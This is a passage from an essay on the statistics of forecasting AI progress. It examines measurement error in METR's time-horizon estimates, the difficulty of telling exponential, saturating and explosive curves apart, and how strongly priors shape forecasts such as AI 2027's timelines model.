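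SIMEX also depends on the kind of error. METR assumed that each recorded time is the true time plus noise. Sometimes there is instead Berkson error, where the true time is scattered around an assigned value. For example, METR assigned 8 hours to every task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, because it had given people 8 hours for each. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding noise can produce the same rising curve under either kind of error, so extrapolating back under Berkson error corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. In an example with METR's noise levels, this made a related statistic 5.5% to 9.9% too low.

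METR repeated the correction with other curves:

| Method | Corrected 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Change from uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% |
| Logistic with one slope for all AIs | 7 h 51 min | −6% |
| Weibull survival curve | 6 h 49 min | −39% |

The corrected estimates are much closer together than the uncorrected ones, which is mildly reassuring about the choice of curve. Their agreement doesn't test the correction itself, because all four rows are based on the same assumptions about noise and extrapolation. A cruder approach, capping task times at 8 hours, reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

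Simulated histories could test SIMEX directly. A tester would invent tasks with known true times and AIs with known horizons, add both kinds of error to the times, and check whether SIMEX brings the estimated horizons closer to the known ones. METR lists simulations among the ways it hopes to study the noise further.

### Are longer tasks always harder?

Even with perfectly measured human times, time horizon estimates could be wrong, because METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption for the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line relating log time to difficulty with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that could rise at different rates but never fall.

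The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is overhead, which makes a task longer without making it much harder for an AI. In recordings that METR watched for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

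Nguyen and Fithian compared two versions of their model with the shared-slope logistic curve, the best performer in METR's own comparison. They trained each model on about four fifths of the task families and scored its predictions on the rest, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in all. Both versions did better than the logistic curve on every measure. The measures are far from independent, because they are all based on the same predictions. For most individual AIs, the difference was within the margin of error.

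The improvement came mostly from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the flat region affects the past trend more than the latest estimates.

Their second version also estimates each AI's ability on an abstract scale, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to record relative ability well, but its labels in minutes are less trustworthy in the flat region.

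Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether the logistic model could have produced data like METR's. If attempts were independent and the fitted success rates were right, an AI's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but in the real data they do in 83%. Among tasks that take people about the same time, an AI can reliably solve some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

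Repeated attempts are therefore worth less than their number suggests. If GPT-5 solves the mixed third half the time, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 2/3. Six attempts then carry as much information about the success rate at that length as

6 / (1 + 5 × 2/3) ≈ 1.4

independent ones. METR's intervals largely allow for this, because they redraw whole tasks and families. A synthetic history that draws every attempt independently does not, and would make the horizon look easier to estimate than it is.

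### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

A forecast that extends the trend depends more on its slope than on the exact horizon of any one model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in about 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, while making the doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

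As with estimates of training compute, an error that multiplies every recorded time by the same factor doesn't change the slope. METR reported in January 2026 that independent noise also had very little effect on the original results. An error that grows with task length has a small effect over the whole record. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Overstating the longest tasks by a factor of 2 relative to the shortest would add one doubling and make the estimated doubling time about 7% too short.

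Recent trends are more sensitive to measurement error because they span fewer doublings. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error in the estimates could make progress appear to accelerate in 2025 or hide a real acceleration.

The direction of the error isn't clear. Noise makes the longest recorded times too long on average. But METR counts only successful human attempts, and on long tasks often fewer than half succeed. If the people who fail would have needed more time, the recorded times are too short, and METR is underestimating both the best models' time horizons and the pace of progress.

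A made-up example shows how much a bend in the trend can matter. Suppose the measured horizon has risen from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year. It has doubled every four months, and at that rate it will reach 167 hours in 15 months. If both true horizons are 36% lower than measured, the wait becomes 18 months. If only the latest horizon is 36% lower, at 7.7 hours, the doubling time is five months and the wait is about 23 months. The SIMEX results resemble the second case, since the correction was large only for the newest models. The regularisation mistake was worse in this respect, because it lowered the early horizons as well as raising the late ones.

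METR found a strong example of a bent trend in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Annotators had sorted the problems by how long they should take an engineer familiar with the code. METR used 3.9 minutes for the easiest group, but the four problems it tested from that group took its contractors 33 minutes on average. For two harder problems, the estimate of 2 hours was about right. The time estimates for easy problems were therefore far too low, which lowered the measured horizons of the weaker models. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose 6-fold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain some of the gap.

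Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Points near that limit have the most influence on whether the trend appears to bend. Jonas Moss fitted four different trajectories to examine whether it does.

### The closest thing to a recovery test

No one appears to have published a recovery test of the 50% horizon itself. The closest is by Zhao, who simulated results on METR's real task lists to test an estimator of whether an AI's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task.

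Other researchers had concluded from the shape of the success curve that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curve can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. In one simulation, every task had a constant risk of failure, but some tasks were harder than others. The usual fit returned a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means constant risk and anything lower is normally read as falling risk.

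Zhao's alternative uses how often two attempts at the same task both succeed, which separates differences between tasks from changes within them. In the simulations, the true value of the estimated parameter was 0.5 or 1. The average error was between 0.035 and 0.062, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 88% to 95% of cases. With 40 simulations per setting, a measured coverage of 88% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the true coverage is below 95%. Zhao calls the results illustrations, not a guarantee of coverage.

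The simulated data came from the same statistical model that the estimator assumes. One assumption of that model is that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with two AI models on chains of simple calculations, and it failed. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 steps right when the chain had 24 steps, but only 573 of 800 did when it had 48. METR's pass/fail records generally can't reveal such an effect, because they show only whether the AI finished the task.

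The same approach would work for the 50% horizon, with METR's real task list and simulated AIs whose known horizons range from a few minutes to 16 hours. The simulated data should include noisy human times, occasional failures on trivial tasks, repeated attempts that agree about 83% of the time, and a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. The tester should score the individual horizons and the doubling time separately, since an estimator can be badly biased on one and nearly right on the other.

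## Telling exponential, saturating and explosive growth apart

Even with exact time horizons, a forecaster would have to choose which curve to extend, and the candidates can look alike for years. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. In saturating growth, it lengthens as the quantity approaches a ceiling. In explosive growth, it shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date.

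### How long the curves stay together

The usual model of saturating growth is the logistic curve, a type of S-curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when S reaches half the ceiling, and α is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential. When S has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential it began as is higher by a factor of

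1/(1 − f).

At 10% of the ceiling, this factor is only 1.11, and at 50% it is 2. If the quantity initially doubles every six months, it takes about 19 months to grow from 10% to 50% of the ceiling.

The gap is even smaller for a forecaster who fits an exponential to the whole record, because the slowdown lowers the fitted growth rate. If the record runs from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential is about 25% too high at the end of the record. By comparison, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11.

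For explosive growth, suppose a quantity's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first n doublings then take 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months in total, so the quantity becomes infinite at 60 months.

| Doublings so far | Months elapsed | Lead over constant six-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.6 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 34.2 | 4.9 times |
| 12 | 43.1 | 28 times |
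| 20 | 52.7 | 2,400 times |

Suppose a forecaster receives one measurement a month, each with an independent error of about 30%, and knows the size of the error. After 20 months, a test for curvature at the 5% level would detect the acceleration in only about 10% of synthetic histories. Detecting it in 80% of them takes about 32 months, by which time the quantity has doubled seven times and is 28 months from reaching infinity.

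The same test on a logistic curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling would detect the slowdown in about 40% of histories by the time the curve reaches half its ceiling, and in 80% by about two thirds. Real AI records are much sparser than one frontier measurement a month. Detecting a bend also doesn't locate the ceiling or the date of the explosion.

### Fitted ceilings are usually too low

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured how accurately a fit recovers the ceiling of an S-curve. They made about 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. According to a rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

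In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis recalls the study as having 40,000 fits and gives the confidence as 95%. The difference is small, but the original figure is safer to use.

The rule is hard to apply during growth, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half the curve. Modis also warns that fitting programs are generally biased towards a low ceiling and that noise worsens the bias. A fit with too low a ceiling overstates how much of the curve the data cover, so the data can seem to satisfy the rule when they don't. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, one such forecast, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18% too low ten years later.

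Market researchers found a similar bias in the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads through independent purchases and imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, simulated sales histories from the model and fitted the same model to them. Under realistic conditions, the fit could underestimate the final number of buyers by 20% and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30%. The bias grew when the data were noisier, had fewer points or ended further below the true final number of buyers.

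The simulated data came from the same curve that the estimator fitted, a setup called an inverse crime. The estimator still failed, so the bias can't be due to using the wrong curve. Van den Bulte and Lilien also examined twelve real innovations and found that the estimated market kept growing as more sales data came in. On average, a 10% rise in the number of buyers so far went with a 5% rise in the estimated final number. When they tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

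An estimated ceiling just above the latest data point is weak evidence that growth is about to stop, because fits to noisy data tend to put the ceiling there even when the true one is much higher.

### A slowdown that may not end in a peak

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many forecasters tried to predict when cases would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested whether this was possible with a simple model of an epidemic under lockdown. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. If R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start, lockdown eventually lowers this number to

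R₀ × p/(p + q).

If the reproduction number falls below 1, cases peak and then decline. If it drops but stays above 1, cases keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends downwards either way, so the bend doesn't show which is happening.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 26% chance happen about a quarter of the time, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

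They then removed measurement error by simulating an epidemic with known parameters. In the simulation, the doubling time lengthened from under two days to about a month, but the lockdown never brought the epidemic under control. Even with complete, noise-free data from the growth phase, the fit left a 3% chance of control and a wide range of possible case numbers. More days of data didn't always narrow the range.

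Castro and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are inherently limited even with perfect data. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the estimator had to treat the size of the noise as unknown even though the data were exact. Still, a real forecaster wouldn't know that the data were exact either.

They also point out that some popular growth curves, including the generalised logistic, can't represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. A forecaster who fits one of these curves will predict an end to growth whatever the data. The same is true of an S-curve fitted to AI progress.

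### Simulated histories of the world economy

The best-known explosive forecast is for the world economy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The core of the model is

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last by a factor of 2^(−B), and output becomes infinite on a finite date. The earlier example with 10% shorter doublings has a B of about 0.15. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 32% less time than the one before.

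Roodman added random shocks to the fitted model and used it to generate 10,000 alternative histories. Real output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Like the Adelmans' artificial business cycles, this result shows that the model can produce a realistic history. It is only moderate evidence that the model is right, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same history.

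Starting from 2019, the best-fitting model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. That probability accounts for random shocks, but not for the possibility that the fitted parameters or the form of the model are wrong. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, not as a literal prediction.

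In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to output up to 1700, simulated paths to 1820, and found that real output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. When he repeated this for other dates, again using only earlier data, the real values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and show no pattern over time. The model matched 12,000 years of output well overall, but it missed both the surge of the nineteenth century and the steadier growth of recent decades.

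Roodman also simulated a more detailed economy with technology, capital, population and human capital. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper on this work, compares two runs that differ only in the starting level of the three inputs other than population, which is 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800, while the second never escapes poverty. In another version, growth uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. A forecaster who saw only the early part of these histories would have little chance of predicting which outcome would follow.

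In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar explosive curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now arrived. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Four curves through METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) models AI ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve, each fitted to METR's results, including those for GPT-5.2. It uses an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. On the model's ability scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. The middle of the S-curve is also nearly straight, so an AI trend that will eventually saturate can look exponential for a long time.

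The four curves predicted left-out results about equally well, with scores within about 6 points of each other. They gave very different forecasts:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
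| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months on the first milestone and by 31 months on the second. The intervals are also too narrow because Moss treated the human task times as exact.

The score comes from leaving out one observation at a time. The model still has the same AI's results on other tasks, so it can predict the missing one well whatever curve it uses for long-term growth. To compare the curves as forecasts, a tester would have to leave out all the later AIs.

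The power law can represent growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and the fit did not support slower growth. But when Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, the estimated date hardly moved from the prior, because the data contained almost no information about it.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the record goes back to 2019 and suggested that some of the curves would fit the earlier years badly. Moss added the older models, and the scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points of each other. The longer record has a kink that none of the four smooth curves can fit, so the extra years didn't help choose between them.

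Moss's other main claim is that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. Moss argues that they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while a randomly chosen task is sometimes much harder. METR researchers disputed this, and Moss conceded that METR's method does not really measure the typical case. The disagreement affects forecasts less than the choice of curve does. Switching from a typical task to a randomly chosen one delays the 125-year milestone at 80% reliability by 10 months with the quadratic and 20 with the straight line. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line delays it by 34 months for a typical task and 44 for a randomly chosen one.

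### The plateau hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had fitted an S-curve to its data and reported that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow in absolute terms, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The wide disagreement between the two fits suggests that the data don't determine the inflection point's date.

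Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because they chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. With squared errors in minutes, missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% counts 225 times as much as missing a one-minute horizon by 100%. A fairer comparison would have included an exponential fitted in the same way as the S-curve.

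Ge and colleagues also evaluated every curve on the data they had used to fit it, so the errors don't show which curve forecasts better. They acknowledge both problems and say their aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their more detailed model explains why progress might look exponential before it stops. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from reasoning. As the first curve flattens, the second keeps the product growing. They prove more generally that the product of any fixed number of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time a curve flattens, and levels off after the last one does. Progress can continue only if new technologies keep adding curves, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

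The fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The data end more than six months before the second date, so they cover less than half of the reasoning curve. By Modis's rule, that is too little to estimate the curve's ceiling to within 20%.

Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, so with Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, the frontier would have reached about 1.7 hours by then. The ceiling would therefore be roughly three and a half hours. METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are both higher, and Opus 4.6 is at twice the ceiling even after the correction for noisy task times. METR used a larger set of tasks for these estimates, so the scales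 may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the Opus results can't distinguish the two. Time horizons from the second half of 2026 could, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides indirect evidence against a plateau, because its record score in November 2026 was above the earlier trend, even after allowing for changes from refitting. But the index is a different measure, and a defender of the two-part model could say that a new breakthrough had added another curve. Supporters of the model would need to define a breakthrough in advance to make the hypothesis testable.

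### Why short forecasts can favour the wrong curve

In its 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI tested each curve on later data, which was not possible with Moss's scores. It fitted eight curves to the early part of a record, predicted the scores that followed, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure of accuracy.

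Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a log scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best curve overall was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, and it counts against the claim that progress had slowed by early 2026.

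This comparison is weaker evidence about a future plateau, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling. The slowest smooth curve is a straight line, and Epoch AI constrained the others to bend only upwards. The curves made of two straight lines could have shown a slowdown, but not a limit. The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models separately.

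There were also few independent tests. The first forecasts for METR's time horizon start in January 2024, which leaves only about four non-overlapping six-month periods. The capabilities index and the mathematics index have about three each. All of these periods come from a record with one major change, the arrival of reasoning models.

A six-month score can also rank the wrong curve higher, even with plenty of data. In the earlier world where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a forecaster with 21 monthly measurements, each with an error of about 30%, can extend either a straight line or a quadratic on a log scale. The table shows how each curve performs over many synthetic histories.

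| Forecast for | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, quadratic | Coverage of 95% interval, straight line | Coverage of 95% interval, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.6 | 50% | 95% |
| 12 months ahead | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 2.6 | 7% | 94% |
| 24 months ahead | Factor of 19 | Factor of 15 | 0% | 90% |

Growth in this world is accelerating, but the straight line has the smaller typical error for the first year. Fitting the quadratic requires estimating the curvature from noisy data, which at short range causes more error than ignoring the curvature. By two years, the quadratic has the smaller typical error. Both forecasts are then poor, but the quadratic's wide interval usually contains the true value, while the straight line's almost never does.

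In Epoch AI's comparison, however, accelerating curves beat the single straight line, so the acceleration must have been large enough to overcome this disadvantage. That supports a real speed-up after 2023. It doesn't settle which accelerating curve to extend for a decade, and Epoch AI says several did well enough that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

A tester could measure how reliable this kind of selection is by generating histories from exponential, saturating and explosive processes, with as few data points as the real records have. The tester would then run Epoch AI's procedure on each history, including a curve with a ceiling among the candidates, to see how often it picks the right family and how much more history it needs to do so reliably.

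## Measuring how much the prior decides the forecast

When a record is too short to distinguish between curves, much of the forecast comes from what the forecaster believed beforehand. Statisticians describe this belief with a probability distribution called the prior, then combine it with the data to get a second distribution called the posterior. Readers usually see only the posterior and can't tell how much of it came from the data, but a simulated test can measure this.

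### Averaging a belief with a measurement

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI capability rises by 0.5 units a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A short benchmark record then gives an estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves. The logarithm of a bell curve is a downward parabola, and the sum of two such parabolas is another one, so the posterior is also a bell curve. Its mean is

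(m/s² + y/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, y is the measurement and e is its standard error. The quantity 1/s² is called the precision. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior and the data, weighted by precision, and the posterior's own precision is the sum of the two.

The prior is 0.5 ± 0.1 and the measurement is 0.1 ± 0.2, so their precisions (1/variance) are 100 and 25. The posterior mean is (100 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.1)/125 = 0.42, with a standard deviation of 1/√125, or about 0.09. The measurement has 25/125 of the weight, or 20%. A reader who saw only "0.42 ± 0.09" might mistake it for a fairly precise measurement, even though the prior has 80% of the weight.

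### The slope test

Few forecasting models are simple enough for a formula like this, but a tester can find the weight by simulation. The tester picks a range of true values, simulates many histories at each one, runs the forecaster's whole procedure on each history with its prior unchanged, and plots the average posterior median against the true value. The slope is 1 if the median rises as much as the true value does, and 0 if the prior alone decides the answer. In the example, the slope is 0.2.

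| True value | Average posterior median | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | Almost 0% |

The true values should extend well beyond the range the forecaster thinks likely. A tester who tried only values between 0.4 and 0.6 would find good coverage and small errors, and might not notice that the forecaster's answer hardly changes when the true value does.

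A forecast with a low slope can still be a good one, because a reasonable prior improves accuracy. In the example, the posterior median has a smaller typical error than the measurement alone whenever the truth lies within about 0.24 (2.4 standard deviations) of the prior's center. The gain disappears when the prior is narrow and centered far from the truth.

With four independent measurements as good as the first, the slope would rise to 0.5, and with 16 it would rise to 0.8. If the slope stays low however much data the tester simulates, the data don't identify the parameter. For example, data don't identify the compute threshold for transformative AI until developers reach it.

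Noise in an explanatory variable can also flatten the slope, as it does with tree rings. The tester can separate the two causes by repeating the test with a much wider prior. If the slope rises towards 1, the prior was flattening it.

A second test takes less work because it needs no simulated histories. The tester keeps the real data, moves the center of the prior and records how far the forecast moves. In the normal case, moving the prior by 0.1 moves the posterior by 0.08, a slope of 0.8. This slope and the slope from the simulated histories, which is 0.2 here, always add up to 1 in the normal case. For a published model, this test may only require changing one setting and rerunning the code.

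### Why calibration checks miss this

A prior predictive check is a standard way to test a Bayesian model on simulated data. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and checks whether the results look plausible. Before any real data come in, this can expose a prior that allows absurd histories, but it doesn't measure how far the data would move the forecast.

The other test, simulation-based calibration, checks whether a program computes posteriors correctly. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) introduced an early version in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, and Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It works as follows:

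1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that value.
3. Run the program on the data and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior it returns.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior. Too many very low and very high counts mean the posteriors are too narrow, while too many middling counts mean they are too wide.

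A program that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass this check. The true value and the 99 draws would all come from the same distribution, so the true value would be equally likely to have any rank among them. The program's 95% intervals would also contain the true value in 95% of simulated histories.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák et al., 2023) closed this gap by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. It recommends the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the simulated data. The true value helped produce those data, so it tends to explain them better than a random draw from the prior does. In the worked example, it would do so in 61% of histories, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior. With a thousand histories, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points, so the difference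 would be easy to detect.

Even the improved check doesn't test whether the prior is sensible. A correctly calculated posterior passes it whether the data carry 2% of the weight or 98%. The intervals in the table have 95% coverage when averaged over the prior, but they almost never contain the true value when it is 0.1.

### A prior that looked neutral

Climate scientists have found it hard to choose a prior that favors no outcome and so lets the data determine the forecast. Many of their estimates of climate sensitivity used a uniform prior, which gave equal probability to every degree up to some limit. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that the results depended critically on the choice of prior.

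A made-up example shows why. Suppose doubling CO2 produces a forcing of 3.6 watts per square metre, and observations put the heat lost per degree of warming at 1.2 ± 0.4. The best estimate of sensitivity is then 3.6 / 1.2 = 3°C. A sensitivity of 15°C implies a heat loss of 0.24 per degree, and one of 20°C implies 0.18. The observations can hardly distinguish them, so the prior decides how much probability these extreme values receive.

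With a uniform prior on the heat loss, the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C is about 7%. With a uniform prior on sensitivity up to 10°C, the same observations give 21%. Extending the limit to 20°C raises the chance to 33%, because this wider prior puts 70% of its probability above 6°C.

Frame and colleagues proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast, which in practice meant making it uniform in the quantity being forecast. In *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) rejected the uniform prior on sensitivity, arguing that nobody believes what it implies about extreme values and that reasonable priors give an upper 95% limit close to 4°C. A prior based on expert opinion may already reflect some of the data, which the analysis would then count twice, but a uniform prior also expresses an opinion,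 and few experts would defend this one.

Later work reduced the prior's influence by adding evidence. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from physical understanding, historical warming and ancient climates. Their 5–95% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C, and it stayed within 2.0 to 5.7°C when they changed the prior and other assumptions. Publishing both ranges shows readers how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

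AI forecasters face the same choice of scale. If they assign equal probability to every doubling time between 2 and 12 months, there is a 60% chance that the doubling time is longer than 6 months. If they instead assign equal probability to every growth rate in the same range, from one to six doublings a year, that chance falls to 20%.

### A long record of failure

Some AI forecasts use a deliberately simple prior. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats AI research as a series of trials that have all so far failed to produce transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's review of timelines models, this method generalizes Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the next trial's chance of success from the results of earlier trials. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for a new field trying to build a machine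 as capable as people. Davidson uses a lower figure based on comparisons with other ambitious projects.

If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, the simplest version gives a chance of

1/(N + n)

on the next trial after n failures. Suppose the trials are calendar years, N is 300 and the count starts in 1956, when the field began. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the yearly chance had fallen from 1/300 to 1/364. The data carry 64/364 of the weight, or 18%, about the same as in the normal example.

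The chance of success in the following m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). For the 16 years to 2036, that is 4.2% with N at 300, 8.9% with N at 100, and 1.5% with N at 1,000. Laplace's original rule gives 20%.

A slope test makes the prior's role clearer by comparing a simulated world where the true yearly chance of success is 1/100 with one where it is 1/1,000. About 53% of histories in the first world and 94% in the second reach 2020 without a success. Because these histories all contain only failures, the forecaster gives the same 4.2% chance of success by 2036 in each, although the true chance is 15% in the first world and 1.6% in the second.

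Epoch AI lists other choices that affect the forecast, including the starting date, the update rule and the definition of a trial. If the field is growing, counting researcher-years instead of calendar years places more of the trials in the future. Epoch AI's summary gives the method's chances of transformative AI as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Because the method openly starts from a prior and uses little else, readers are unlikely to mistake those figures for measurements. They could more easily make that mistake with a model that fits a detailed curve to real data.

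### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when AI would automate programming. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extended METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025. They gave these central estimates:

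| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

Both forecasters got a median of 2027, even though the two required horizons differ by a factor of about 80. The shrinking doubling times help explain this. With them, the horizon reaches 1.5 working months after 29 months and ten working years 8 months later, before adjustments for cost or for AI speeding up its own development. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be 28 months.

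In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code, pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on the date when the shrinking-doubling curve becomes infinite. The model treated both the starting horizon and the 10% rate as certain, although the 10% rate was one of its most influential numbers.

A Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

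This was a crude slope test. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 doublings, which would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the curve with shrinking doubling times, starting that much lower delays reaching a ten-year horizon by only eight months. The median moved further because about half of the simulations did not use that curve. In the simulations that did, the measured level of AI ability hardly affected the date. Nobody would forecast from 15 nanoseconds, though, and such a curve can still be a useful approximation over a short range.

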